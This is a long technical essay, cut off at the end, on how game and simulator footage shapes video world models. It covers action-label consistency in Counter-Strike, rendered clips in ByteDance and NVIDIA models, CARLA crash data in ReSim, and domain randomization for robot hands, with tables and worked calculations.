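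To find out why, they developed a check called action-state consistency. For every uninterrupted key press, software measures how far the picture shifts in the direction that key should move it. It then combines these shifts into a typical response for each key and press length.

| Measurement | CS:GO | CS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak screen motion per key press | 1.4 to 2.1 times the CS2 value | 1 |
| Motion after release, compared with motion while the key is held | 112% to 126% | 76% to 78% |
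| Response to "backward", compared with "forward" | 26% | 80% |

CS2's motion is more physically plausible, since a player should slow down after releasing a key, but its footage produced the worse game model. Desai and colleagues think the size of the motion matters most, because a larger shift gives the network a stronger signal about what each key does.

*Pre-Trained Video Generative Models as World Simulators* (He, Zhang and colleagues) offers some support for this. The paper argues that ordinary losses count every pixel equally, which means much of a model's training goes toward backgrounds that no action affects. Giving more weight to pixels that change between frames improved the response of the paper's models to actions.

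### When a key press and its effect come apart

Game engines sometimes delay the effect of a key press on purpose. With input buffering, the engine stores a key press that comes slightly too early and acts on it once the action is possible. If a player presses "jump" just before landing, the jump starts a few frames later. The same key therefore has an immediate effect in some clips and a delayed one in others.

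Lag compensation allows for network delay, typically by having the server check a shot against where the target was a moment earlier, as the shooter saw it. A target can therefore take damage just after reaching cover, so the outcome does not match the current picture. Desai and colleagues name both features as ways that games break the link between action and effect, but do not show that either one caused the measured differences. Lag compensation is an unlikely cause, since it mainly affects shots and they measured movement.

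They also note that the two games run on different generations of engine, which could account for part of the gap. The CS:GO labels may also contribute, because Pearce and Zhu found inconsistent delays between an action, its record in the game's data and its appearance on screen. Suppose a player holds a key for four frames while the picture shifts by 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels, then by 6, 4 and 2 after release. If the labels run two frames ahead of the picture, the frames marked as "held" show shifts of 0, 0, 2 and 4. The largest shifts then seem to come after release, even though the player began slowing down as soon as the key was released.

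Inferred labels could produce the other differences too. Rules based on speed tend to miss key presses that had little effect, so the presses they find show more motion on average. They could also mislabel a player who slows down while switching weapons as pressing "backward", which would make that key's effect look weak.

Existing data could test this. Pearce and Zhu also recorded 3.3 hours of CS:GO on the same map with software that logged the actual keys. If the unusual responses disappear in those recordings, the labels caused them. If they remain, the engine or the players' behaviour is a more likely explanation.

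### What the video scores missed

Desai and colleagues conclude that standard video scores did not show which model was worse. The evidence is strongest for LPIPS, which measures how different generated frames look from the recorded ones (lower is better). On CS2 clips, the CS2 model scored 0.479 and the original DIAMOND 0.605, even though DIAMOND was better to play. The CS2 model's lower score is partly due to being tested on its own game.

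The evidence for Fréchet Video Distance is weaker. The CS2 model's best score, 2.90 million, was slightly better than DIAMOND's 2.97 million, but it came from early in training. When the model reached its best LPIPS, its Fréchet distance was 3.67 million, which was 23% worse than DIAMOND's and consistent with the players' judgments.

Those players were the researchers themselves. They knew which model they were playing and followed no formal scoring procedure, so their expectations could have affected their judgments.

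This matters most for the attempted fix, in which the researchers tried four ways of selecting CS2 clips for further training or for training from scratch. Only one, which favoured clips with large motion per key press, seemed to make the model more playable. Favouring collisions did not help, although that model had only brief extra training. The researchers did not try favouring clips with small motion, so they cannot rule out that some other change in training would have worked as well. The cause of the difference between the two models remains unknown.

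Action-state consistency is still a useful check before training because it can reveal delayed labels and keys with erratic effects, but it cannot show that a game's physics is realistic. Some games let a character jump shortly after stepping off a ledge, and such a game would pass the check if it allowed this every time. The software compares each key press with an expected range of motion that the user supplies. For a model of the real world, that range would have to come from real measurements.

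### Correct in the game, wrong on the street

*Diffusion Models Are Realtime Game Engines* (2025) describes a neural version of the shooting game DOOM and defines the game's correct behaviour by the logic of its program. By that standard, a model of Counter-Strike should reproduce every rule of the engine, even the unrealistic ones. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that games combine physics-like motion with rules for things like scores and inventories. Whether a prediction is an inherited error therefore depends on what someone uses the model for.

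| Prediction | As a model of Counter-Strike | As a model of a real street |
|---|---|---|
| A person who dies reappears elsewhere | Correct | Inherited error |
| A person stops at a parked car | Correct | Correct |
| A person walks through a parked car | Error | Error, but not inherited from the engine |

Several experiments have tested what models trained on games carry over to realistic scenes. In *From Virtual Games to Real-World Play*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video generator on 80,000 clips from the racing game Forza Horizon 5, labelled "move forward", "turn left" or "turn right". When they used only these clips, a real bicycle gradually turned into a game-style car and followed none of the commands. Adding real bicycle footage without command labels raised the success rate to 72.5%, and also adding footage of real vehicles and pedestrians raised it to 91.7%.

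The game's controls therefore transferred to real objects once the model had seen those objects move. It is unknown whether the game's driving physics transferred too. The success rate measures only whether the motion matched the command, so a bicycle that turned like a Forza car could have counted as a success. Evaluators also compared pairs of videos from different models, but they made a single choice based on both realism and how well the video followed the command, so their choices don't show whether the physics was right. The commands also moved the camera when a scene had no obvious object to control. The model must have learned to link commands to camera movement from the game, since the real clips had no commands.

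A game's appearance can carry over too. Yu and colleagues found that training directly on Minecraft made other scenes look like Minecraft. They reduced this effect by training one set of added parameters on the game's style and another on its controls, then removing the style parameters. The model still learned its controls from Minecraft, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether it also learned the game's movement physics.

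For *Game2World Engine*, Shen, Jin and Chen (2026) trained two copies of a video generator on the same 5,442 gameplay clips, but added health bars, maps and other on-screen graphics to one copy's clips. On general prompts, an automated judge scored the copy trained with graphics slightly lower for motion (−0.367 against −0.298). This controlled comparison shows a game feature affecting a general video model, but the feature is an overlay rather than a rule about how objects move.

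The clearest transfer of a movement rule was deliberate. To stop models from passing through walls, Dai and colleagues trained a small network on Unreal Engine scenes and used it to replace unsafe commands. This reduced failures from 74% to 16% of routes, and it also worked on pictures from outside the engine. But the replacement commands follow a common game convention in which a player who hits a wall at an angle slides along it without friction, as a real pedestrian or robot would not. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), switching a simulator between blocking agents on contact and letting them slide changed the success rates of navigation agents by 11.7 to 39.5 percentage points.

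## Rendered footage in large video models: ByteDance, NVIDIA and a driving model

Developers of large video models usually add rendered footage to a much bigger collection of real clips, to teach the model things the real clips show badly or not at all. ByteDance did this for gymnastics and sweeping camera moves, NVIDIA for five fields including robotics and warehouse safety, and a team of driving researchers for crashes. Rendered footage raised most of the scores in all three projects. But none of the projects checked acceleration, bounce or friction against real measurements, so the models could also have learned incorrect motion from the footage.

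### Backflips, camera orbits and plain backgrounds

In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than 200 million real videos. They used Blender to render 32,847 clips of still objects with a moving camera, and Unreal Engine to render 18,364 clips of people in motion. They then continued training the model on a mixture of these clips and real video.

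They tested three abilities. The first was large body movement, such as breakdancing and backflips, during which generated people often lose or swap limbs. The second was a "spin shot", in which the camera circles an object. The third was placing a moving subject on a plain coloured background, so that an editor can cut it out. Each row of the table below covers 10 prompts, with two videos per prompt, and people judged whether each video succeeded.

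| Task | Original model | After adding rendered clips | Best of Kling 1.6, Runway Gen-3 and Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics | 9% | 61% | 15% |
| Dancing | 30% | 86% | 44% |
| Spin shot | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| Plain background | 26% | 84% | 4% |

The percentages are imprecise because each row has 20 videos, but gains of 52 to 60 points are much too large to be due to chance. The spin shots also worked for animals, food and landscapes, none of which appeared in the rendered clips.

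The improved model had more training than the original, which could explain some of the gain, but a second experiment makes this unlikely to be the main cause. In that experiment, a video counted as a success if it followed the prompt and showed no trace of the rendered style.

| Share of rendered clips | 3,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 40% | 60% |
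| 50% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 80% |

After the same number of steps, the model with a higher share of rendered footage always did better. Training for 3,000 steps with 50% rendered footage used as many rendered clips as training for 15,000 steps with 10%, and the success rates were close, at 55% and 60%. The total amount of rendered footage therefore seems to matter more than its share at this stage of training. With 50% rendered footage, the success rate stopped rising between 10,000 and 15,000 steps, and the rendered style began to show in the failures.

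### What the judges did not look at

"Physical fidelity" has a narrow meaning in these tests. Under the guidelines for dancing and gymnastics, judges were to check that the body stayed intact and ignore whether the movement looked natural, so a backflip at the wrong speed could pass.

For example, a gymnast whose centre of mass rises half a metre stays in the air for 2√(2 × 0.5 / 9.81), or 0.64 seconds. If an animator played the flip at 80% of its proper speed, it would last 0.80 seconds, as if gravity were 6.3 m/s² instead of 9.81, though the limbs would still be in the right place. Nobody has reported such a fault in these clips, but the published tests would not have detected one.

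The automatic measures also concern shape. For the spin shots, Zhao and colleagues used software that reconstructs a 3D scene from the frames and measures how far each reconstructed point lies from its position in the picture. Averaged over all points, the error fell only from 1.159 to 1.077, and Kling's was lower, at 0.972. The researchers prefer to compare the 1,000 best points, where the error fell from 0.437 to 0.135. That comparison favours their model, because its best 1,000 are picked from about 43,000 points, compared with about 17,000 for the baseline. The average over all points is biased against their model, because its faster camera makes points harder to match. The real improvement in 3D consistency probably lies between the two results.

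Camera placement also had a large effect on what the model learned, as the choice of distances did in the falling-object experiments. When the rendered clips showed people from random angles, bodies collapsed in 87% of generated videos. The rate was 42% with only frontal views and 23% with a mixture of frontal and following shots, which is closer to how people film each other.

### Separating the motion from the look

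Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to learn how bodies move without learning to make them look computer-generated. Their simplest method was to put tags such as "rendered" or "animated" in the captions of the rendered clips and leave them out when asking for a realistic video. In a test on dance moves, the success rate rose from 12.5% without tags to 90% with them.

The ideal predictor described earlier would use only real clips for an untagged prompt. The actual model also reproduced movements from the rendered clips, but its output had little of their rendered style.

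The other words in the captions probably explain this. The model performed a breakdance step called the uprock successfully in 98% of videos with detailed captions that named or described each move, but in only 2% with generic captions. The network may have linked the rendered style to the tag and the movement to the description of the move. If so, a tag does little to keep wrong motion out of other videos, because a prompt for the move would reproduce the timing in the rendered clips.

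Some of the rendered style still appeared in the generated videos, so the researchers developed a method called SimDrop to remove it. SimDrop builds on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique. At each step of turning noise into video, the model makes one prediction from the user's prompt and another from a "negative" prompt, which describes what to avoid. The program then uses the difference between the two predictions to push the video closer to the user's prompt and further from the negative one.

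SimDrop adds a second model, whose only job is to represent the rendered style:

1. The researchers train this reference model on the rendered clips, with captions that leave out whatever they want to keep. To keep human motion, they describe the person and the room but not the movement.
2. During generation, the reference model also makes two predictions, from its own positive and negative prompts. These prompts leave out the movement as well.
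3. The program subtracts a small multiple of the difference between those two predictions, which steers the video away from the rendered style.

In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, slightly simplified, the result of each step is

V_θ(x, t) + β [V_θ(x, t) − V_θ(x, n)] − α [V_σ(x, t̂) − V_σ(x, n̂)].

Here x is the partly cleaned video, V_θ the main model and V_σ the reference model. The main model's positive and negative prompts are t and n, and the reference model's are t̂ and n̂. The researchers set β to 7.5 and tried values of 0.1 and 0.2 for α, so the correction is small compared with the ordinary push. With α at 0.2, judges preferred the video made with SimDrop in 39% of comparisons, saw no difference in 53% and preferred the one without it in 8%. In the examples, colours and faces look more natural with SimDrop.

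SimDrop probably won't remove wrong motion. The reference model's prompts leave out the movement, so the difference between its two predictions should contain little information about how long a backflip lasts. The subtraction then leaves the flip as the main model learned it, including any timing errors. In principle, researchers could build a reference model for bad motion and subtract that, but they would first need to know which part of the motion was bad.

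When SimDrop works, it also makes an inherited error harder to notice. Plastic skin and flat lighting give viewers some reason to doubt the movement, but after the correction, the same movement appears in a video that looks filmed.

Lowering the rendering quality had the opposite effect. When Zhao and colleagues did this, success fell from 83% to 42% in gymnastics and from 95% to 18% on plain backgrounds. They conclude that physical fidelity transfers less well from poor renderings. That fits the earlier calculation, in which a crude picture kept simulated physics from carrying over to real scenes. But the judges also rejected people who looked animated, so the lower scores may partly reflect appearance rather than movement.

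### Five simulated datasets from NVIDIA

NVIDIA used rendered footage on a larger scale in a family of models it released in June 2026. Its technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes five simulated datasets.

| Dataset | What it shows | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Wrecking balls, balls in a mixer, balls rolling down ramps and through rows of pins | 76,489 simulations, each from four cameras |
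| Robots | Humanoid movement, arms handling objects, collisions | 386,270 clips |
| Driving | Cars cutting in, pedestrians, bad weather, emergency vehicles | 264,000 clips |
| People | One to nine people, indoors and in city streets | 236,937 clips |
| Warehouses | Forklift near-misses and collisions, fires, workers picking up boxes | About 123,000 clips |

The datasets show events that cameras rarely catch, such as a forklift hitting a shelf. The physical-interaction set also records the mass, friction and bounciness of every object.

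They also contain patterns that come from how people built them. About a third of the driving clips involve pedestrians, yet the whole dataset has only eight pedestrian models and three variations of pedestrian animation. In the warehouse set's four scenarios, a forklift can narrowly miss a person or hit a shelf, but it never hits a person. A model trained only on this set could therefore predict that forklifts always miss people. NVIDIA used automatic filters and a vision-language model to find visible simulation artifacts in the robot clips. These checks can catch a hand passing through a table, but they would probably miss a ball that bounces a little too low.

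NVIDIA also measured how similar the simulated clips were to the footage the model had already been trained on. Clips from that original collection had an average similarity of 0.80 to their nearest cluster in the collection, against 0.59 to 0.71 for the simulated sets. *Cosmos 3* presents this as evidence that simulation fills gaps in the real footage. According to the weight formula, real footage can also do least to correct a simulator in those gaps. The measurement doesn't show how large the gaps are, since a common event can score as unfamiliar just because it looks rendered.

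### Does variety cancel the errors?

To measure the effect of each dataset, NVIDIA trained a separate copy of its smaller model, Cosmos3-Nano, on each of the five sets and another copy on all five together. It then used the PAIBench benchmark to score the videos each copy generated from text. The table shows how much each copy's score changed from the original model's, on a 100-point scale.

| Added footage | Overall | Visual quality | Common sense | Driving | Robots | Industry | People | Physics |
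|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 79.67 | 72.46 | 91.89 | 70.86 | 87.37 | 88.66 | 85.46 | 94.58 |
| Physical interaction | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.32 | −1.42 | +0.80 | +0.85 | −0.69 | +0.14 |
| Robots | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.33 | −1.03 | +0.23 | −1.22 | −0.47 | −0.08 |
| Driving | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.52 | −0.38 | +0.89 | +0.26 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| People | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.66 | +0.47 | +1.23 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
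| Warehouses | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.45 | +0.29 | +0.60 | −0.03 | −0.45 | +0.21 |
| All five | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.51 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.13 | −0.47 | +0.09 |

The mixture improved every score here except the one for people. It also raised a ninth score, the average across subjects, by 0.10. *Cosmos 3* concludes that diversity "suppresses individual source biases". NVIDIA included all five datasets, along with high-quality real video, in a later training stage for its final model.

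Part of the table supports that conclusion. On driving scenes, the mixture gained 0.33, while the five sets used separately averaged a loss of 0.41. The mixture also avoided the losses of more than a point that the robot and physical-interaction sets caused on their own. On robots, however, it gained 0.31, less than the five sets' average gain of 0.75.

The scores for people show what variety cannot do. All five datasets lowered this score, by an average of 0.51, and the mixture lowered it by nearly the same amount, 0.47. A short calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose the error from source i is b + uᵢ, where b is common to all the sources and uᵢ is particular to one. The average error over k sources is

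b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k) / k.

As k grows, the particular errors tend to cancel if they point in different directions, but b stays the same size. NVIDIA built these datasets largely with its own Isaac Sim and Omniverse software. If two datasets use the same engine with the same settings, mixing them does not reduce that engine's errors. For example, the low momentum transfer that Isaac Sim showed in the Newton's cradle test could appear in every dataset with similar collisions.

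All of this assumes that the changes are real, but most are very small, and *Cosmos 3* does not indicate how much the scores would vary if NVIDIA repeated the training. If content mattered, each dataset should help most with its own subject. But the driving set lowered the driving score, the people set lowered the people score, and the warehouse set barely changed the industry score. Averaged over the five datasets, the change in the matching subject was −0.08. The largest gain on robot scenes came from footage of people. The table is therefore weak evidence for any claim about particular biases, including the claim that variety removes them. The drop in the people score is more convincing because all six trained models show it.

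### Physics scores and picture scores

The overall PAIBench score is the average of a quality score and a subject-matter score. The quality score combines the steadiness of the subject and background, the smoothness of the motion, the attractiveness and sharpness of the picture, and overall consistency. A video of a ball falling smoothly at half the correct acceleration could score well on all of these. *Cosmos 3* reports that the mixture had the best quality score, at 72.56, but its table lists 72.72 for the robot set.

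The physics score is more relevant, but it started at 94.58, which left little room for improvement. It also cannot be measuring acceleration, since Cosmos3 models generated falls with accelerations far below real gravity in the GAUGE tests. Adding the physical-interaction dataset raised the score by 0.14, less than the warehouse dataset did. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model learned correct or incorrect collisions from the balls and pins.

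NVIDIA's Cosmos-HumanEval benchmark tests physics more directly. Two people answer up to 16 yes-or-no questions about each video, some of them about physical laws, and a third person settles disagreements. The published comparison of simulated datasets does not include scores from this benchmark.

NVIDIA attributes the lower scores for people to simulators that miss subtleties of human appearance, motion and behaviour. The score does not separate these three, so the loss could come entirely from the look of rendered skin. Rendered people did help ByteDance's model, but it had failed at 91% of gymnastics videos before it saw rendered gymnasts, while Cosmos3-Nano already scored 85 on scenes of people. Rendered people can help with movements that a model usually gets wrong and still do slight harm where it is already good.

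### Crashes that happen only in simulation

Recordings of real driving mostly show careful drivers, but a world model must also predict the results of bad decisions. If its training footage never shows a car leaving the road, the model may show the car staying in its lane whatever the steering command. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with CARLA, an open driving simulator in which crashes harm no one.

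The driving model learned from about 4 million clips of driving from the internet, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM (a dataset of real driving with recorded trajectories), and 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator. A competent program drove the car in roughly half of the CARLA clips, and in the rest a program chose speeds and steering angles at random, often with dangerous results. The finished model takes nine frames of video and a planned path, and generates the next four seconds of video.

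The danger in this design is that the look of a clip and its outcome go together.

| | Ordinary driving | Dangerous driving |
|---|---|---|
| Real footage | About 4.1 million clips | Very few |
| CARLA footage | About 44,000 clips | About 44,000 clips |

If all the CARLA clips had shown dangerous driving, the model could have learned that rendered streets lead to crashes. The 44,000 ordinary CARLA clips prevent this by making safe driving as likely as dangerous driving on rendered streets. But in the training data, streets that look real still almost never lead to a crash. Two rules therefore fit the data equally well: "a car that steers into a barrier hits it" and "a car that steers into a barrier hits it if the street looks rendered". Developers need the model to learn the first rule because they want to use the model on real streets.

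The second rule could affect the generated video in two ways. Given a dangerous command in a real scene, the model might ignore the command and keep the car safe, or it might follow the command while the picture looks increasingly like CARLA as the crash approaches.

CARLA clips make up only 2% of the total, but they probably have a much greater influence on how the model responds to commands. The internet videos have no detailed record of the car's path. The training program hides the path half the time for NAVSIM clips but always shows it for CARLA clips. If training used each clip equally often, about two thirds of the clips with a visible path would come from CARLA.

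### What the driving researchers measured

Yang and colleagues first tested ordinary driving on 540 scenes from Waymo, a real dataset kept out of training. They estimated the car's path from each generated video and compared it with the intended path. Even real video had an error of 0.58 on this test. The error was 1.18 for a version trained without CARLA and 0.86 for the full model. If we subtract the 0.58 from both, adding simulated footage roughly halved the model's error.

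No recording shows what should have happened after a dangerous command, so the researchers asked people to compare videos from different models. The full model got the most votes for both following the path and realism, ahead of the version without CARLA. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of the confound, because the model should have lost votes on the path if it often failed to follow dangerous commands, and on realism if its crashes looked like CARLA.

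The vote does not rule out the confound, because a model can win such a comparison and still be worse at crashes than at ordinary driving. A stricter test would use a classifier to check whether the generated frames look more like CARLA as the car nears an obstacle. A vote also can't show whether the crashes were physically right, since a driver who has never been in a collision may not know how far a car slides after hitting a barrier at an angle. Comparing the generated crashes with dashcam recordings of real ones could show this.

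The researchers also used CARLA to judge outcomes. They trained a second network, Video2Reward, to predict the simulator's penalty score from a CARLA clip. The score includes penalties for collisions and driving too slowly. All the training footage was rendered, so the network could not learn to associate the look of real footage with safety, but it did learn CARLA's rules about what counts as bad driving and how much each fault matters.

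They then combined the two networks to choose between two driving programs in 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes, where one program failed and the other succeeded. For each proposed path, the world model generated a video and Video2Reward scored it.

| Method of choosing | NAVSIM driving score |
|---|---|
| Always use the first program | 47.7 |
| Always use the second program | 47.2 |
| Average the two paths | 66.8 |
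| World model trained without CARLA | 69.7 |
| World model trained with CARLA | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

Adding CARLA footage to the world model's training data raised the NAVSIM score by 4.4 points. NAVSIM computes this score without using the generated videos, so the gain is good evidence that simulated footage helped the model tell better paths from worse ones in real scenes. However, a model can choose the better of two paths despite some errors in its predictions. If it exaggerated every crash, it could still rank a safe path above a dangerous one, but its estimates of collision severity would be wrong.

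### Realistic paint over simulated motion

In both ReSim and the ByteDance model, the network can partly distinguish simulated clips from real ones by their appearance. Repainting tools remove that visual difference. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large set of footage of simulated warehouses, hospitals and shops, some of it repainted with NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer 2.5. The tool changes the style to match a text description but keeps every person and forklift on its simulated path. The researchers do not report how much the repainting improved results.

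They made the footage to train programs that locate and track objects, and repainting carries little risk for that use. A box around a walking person is correct even if the person walks strangely. But a video world model learns how the person moves, so it learns simulated motion from a repainted clip, even though the clip looks realistic.

A model can now repaint simulator footage while the simulation runs. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) presents one that turns a stream of depth maps, outlines or similar guides from a simulator into realistic video. A robot's control program can then act in the simulator while it receives the repainted video. NVIDIA says that these models' usefulness for such work still needs independent validation.

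Repainting the CARLA crashes in ReSim's training data would add the missing combination, dangerous driving on streets that look real. The model could then no longer use the look of a street to predict whether a crash is possible. But, as with the forklift pallets, any error in how far the simulated cars slide could pass more easily into predictions for real roads.

A network might still be able to tell where a repainted clip came from. The repainting model may leave faint traces that the network could learn to recognise, as the image models in the study by Esfahani and colleagues partly learned to recognise how their pictures were made. Developers can also keep a tag in the caption that marks the motion as simulated. The ByteDance results suggest that a tag would be better at stopping a model from reproducing the rendered style than the simulated motion. But repainted clips have little rendered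 style left, and nobody has tested what a tag does for them.

The repainted dataset pairs each new clip with the simulated original, which allows a direct experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a video model on the originals and another on the repainted clips, then have both continue real footage of the same kind of scene. The motion is the same in both training sets, so if the copy trained on repainted clips repeated more of the simulator's mistakes, the rendered look would have kept the other copy from carrying them into real footage.

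## What randomized simulators can and cannot correct

Mixing simulated datasets cancels their errors only where the datasets differ. Roboticists create such differences deliberately through domain randomization, and robots trained this way have handled real objects without any real-world training. Most of this evidence is about policies, which choose actions, and only part of the benefit carries over to models that predict video.

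### Random colours and textures

The idea goes back to at least 1997. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed then that people who evolve robot controllers in simulation should completely randomize everything in the simulator that has no basis in reality, and slightly randomize everything that does.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomized the look of simulated scenes to train a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. Every training image had new object positions, lights, camera angles and textures, including unrealistic checkerboards and colour gradients. Object colours were also random, so the network could rely only on shape and size. Its average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres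 on simulated images.

A single picture from an uncalibrated camera gives little information about distance, so Tobin and colleagues made the problem solvable by keeping the table at a fixed height. The network could then rely on that height, and it would probably misplace objects on a taller table.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) compared networks trained with and without visual randomization to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomization, the error was 4.0 degrees on rendered images and 128.8 degrees on real ones, about what random guessing would give. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on rendered images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

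### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's older work on robot hands is still a useful case because the researchers also randomized the physics and tested what happened without that randomization. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy entirely in MuJoCo to turn a block in a five-fingered hand to a target orientation.

The policy was trained in episodes, each with randomly drawn simulator settings. Masses varied between 0.5 and 1.5 times their measured values, friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and joint damping between 0.3 and 3 times. The researchers also changed gravity slightly, delayed the hand's movements, added noise to its measurements and pushed the block with small random forces. The policy received a reward for turning the block toward the target and a penalty for dropping it.

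Training of this kind searches for the policy parameters θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[R(θ, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

Here ξ is one draw of the simulator's settings, p is the distribution the developers chose, R(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected total reward under those settings, and E is the average over all draws. The real world influences the result only through the developers' choice of p.

With every randomization on, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated practice to learn the task, compared with about 3 years in a simulator with fixed settings. The researchers then tried five policies on the real hand, ten times each, and counted how many targets in a row the hand reached in each trial, up to 50.

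| Randomization during training | Median number of targets | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except measurement noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All except physical settings | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except delays, random forces and similar effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

Ten trials are too few to separate the first two rows, but the first and last rows clearly differ. Nine of the ten trials with full randomization reached at least four targets, compared with one of the ten without it. The same policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation, so randomization did not close the gap completely.

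Some of the success came from memory. The settings stayed fixed throughout an episode, so a policy that remembered the block's first movements could adjust to those settings. On the real hand, policies without memory reached a median of only 3 or 3.5 targets. After five seconds of simulated handling, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted correctly from the contents of the network's memory in 80% of cases.

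### Ranges that grow during training

A manually chosen randomization range can stop working when the equipment changes. Akkaya and colleagues ran the 2018 policy on their rebuilt robot hand a year later, and the average number of targets it reached fell from 18.8 to 4.0.

One method chooses the ranges automatically. It starts with one simulator calibrated to the real robot hand. Now and then it sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy does. The range widens if the policy does well enough and narrows if it does badly. A policy trained this way averaged 13.3 targets on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for one trained for the same time with hand-picked ranges. The best policy, trained for much longer, averaged 32.0.

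The same method taught the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, although the researchers did not try to match the simulated cube's physics closely to a real one. In ten trials on the hardest scrambles, which take 26 face turns to solve, the best policy completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. These trials used a cube with sensors inside. When cameras alone tracked the cube, the policy never completed the sequence.

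By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². The range grew because the policy could cope with it, not because anyone had measured such values in the laboratory. Automatic randomization is still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), for example, used it to train policies for turning a cube in a robot hand.

### Errors that every draw shares

According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity*, MuJoCo could not simulate the soft rubber on the hand's fingertips or the stretching of its tendons. Randomizing friction changes how slippery a hard fingertip is, but no value of friction makes it soft. A structural error like this is present in every randomized simulation, however widely the settings vary.

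Newton's cradle, the row of hanging steel balls, shows this in numbers. Suppose a solver makes all five balls move off as one. The last ball then carries a share of the momentum equal to its share of the total mass, which is 20% if all the balls are equal. Now let the mass of each ball vary between 0.5 and 1.5 times its true value, as in the 2018 experiment. The share is lowest when the last ball is as light as possible and the others as heavy as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

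0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 1.5) = 8% and 1.5 / (1.5 + 4 × 0.5) = 43%.

The real cradle passed on 93%, which no random draw of the simulator's settings can reach. Varying the friction would not help either, because friction barely affects a head-on impact. If a robot practised in this simulator, hitting the first ball so that the last one left at a certain speed, it would learn to hit more than four times too fast.

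But if the engine passes the impact from ball to ball and the loss comes from a wrong coefficient of restitution, varying that coefficient between 0.2 and 1 would produce shares from 13% to 100%, so some draws would be close to the real cradle. Developers therefore have to know which setting to vary. Andrychowicz and colleagues had little success when they replaced the block with a ball, and they suspect this was partly because they had not randomized the settings that control rolling.

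A policy can still succeed when none of the randomly sampled simulator settings matches reality. The 2018 policy turned a real block with rubber fingertips, which were never included in its simulations. The random pushes and delays probably helped, because a policy that tolerates small disturbances from any source will also tolerate small errors in the physics engine. However, pushes in random directions are a poor substitute for an error that always acts in the same direction, such as a solver that loses momentum in every impact.

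The researchers also manually repaired some structural errors, which they first had to notice. In the first simulated hand, the two outer joints of a finger bent together by about the same amount, whereas in the real hand one bent before the other. Akkaya and colleagues added simulated tendons and pulleys and recalibrated the hand, which improved performance significantly. Their first simulated Rubik's cube jammed too easily, so they bevelled the edges of its pieces.

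### Policies moved from one engine to another

Training a policy in one physics engine and testing it in another is an easy way to find out how much it depends on its simulator. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, did this for several standard tasks without domain randomization. They trained each combination of task, engine and learning method 100 times with different random starting points. The table shows average scores for two tasks in which a moving cart must keep a pole, or two linked poles, upright.

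| Trained in | Tested in | One pole | Two poles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | MuJoCo | 199 | 1,709 |
| MuJoCo | Bullet | 112 | 1,141 |
| Bullet | Bullet | 182 | 1,855 |
| Bullet | MuJoCo | 2 | 95 |

Policies trained in MuJoCo kept more than half their score in Bullet, but policies trained in Bullet failed almost completely in MuJoCo. A high score in one engine is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work in another, and even weaker evidence that it will work in the real world.

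The study does not show that solver errors caused the failures. A pole balancing on a hinge touches nothing, so the engines' different treatment of contact cannot explain the failure on that task. Different programmers wrote the two versions of each task, and other details may have differed. In another task, with a four-legged robot, most of the measurements from the Bullet version were dummy values.

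Training in several engines at once, as PolySim does for humanoid robots, randomizes the choice of engine along with the other settings. This can correct an error only if at least one engine is close to the truth. None of the three engines that GAUGE tested would meet that condition for the row of steel balls at default settings.

### Why random gravity is worse for a predictor

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. The dynamics gap is the average difference between the next states in simulation and in reality, given the same current state and action. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's scores in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the dynamics gap is large.

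Suppose a robot holds a mug of mass m = 300 grams between two fingers, and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5. Each finger must press with at least mg/(2μ), where g is gravitational acceleration. That is 2.9 newtons under normal gravity and 4.2 newtons at 14 m/s². A policy trained on gravity between 6 and 14 m/s² can press with 4.2 newtons every time and never drop the mug, without estimating the strength of gravity.

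A video model has no equivalent of a firmer grip, because each video has to show the mug falling at some particular rate. If its training clips have random gravity and no labels, the ideal predictor is

p(next | c) = ∫ p(next | c, g) p(g | c) dg,

where c is everything the model has to go on. In words, it averages the predictions for every strength of gravity, weighted by how probable each one is given the frames so far.

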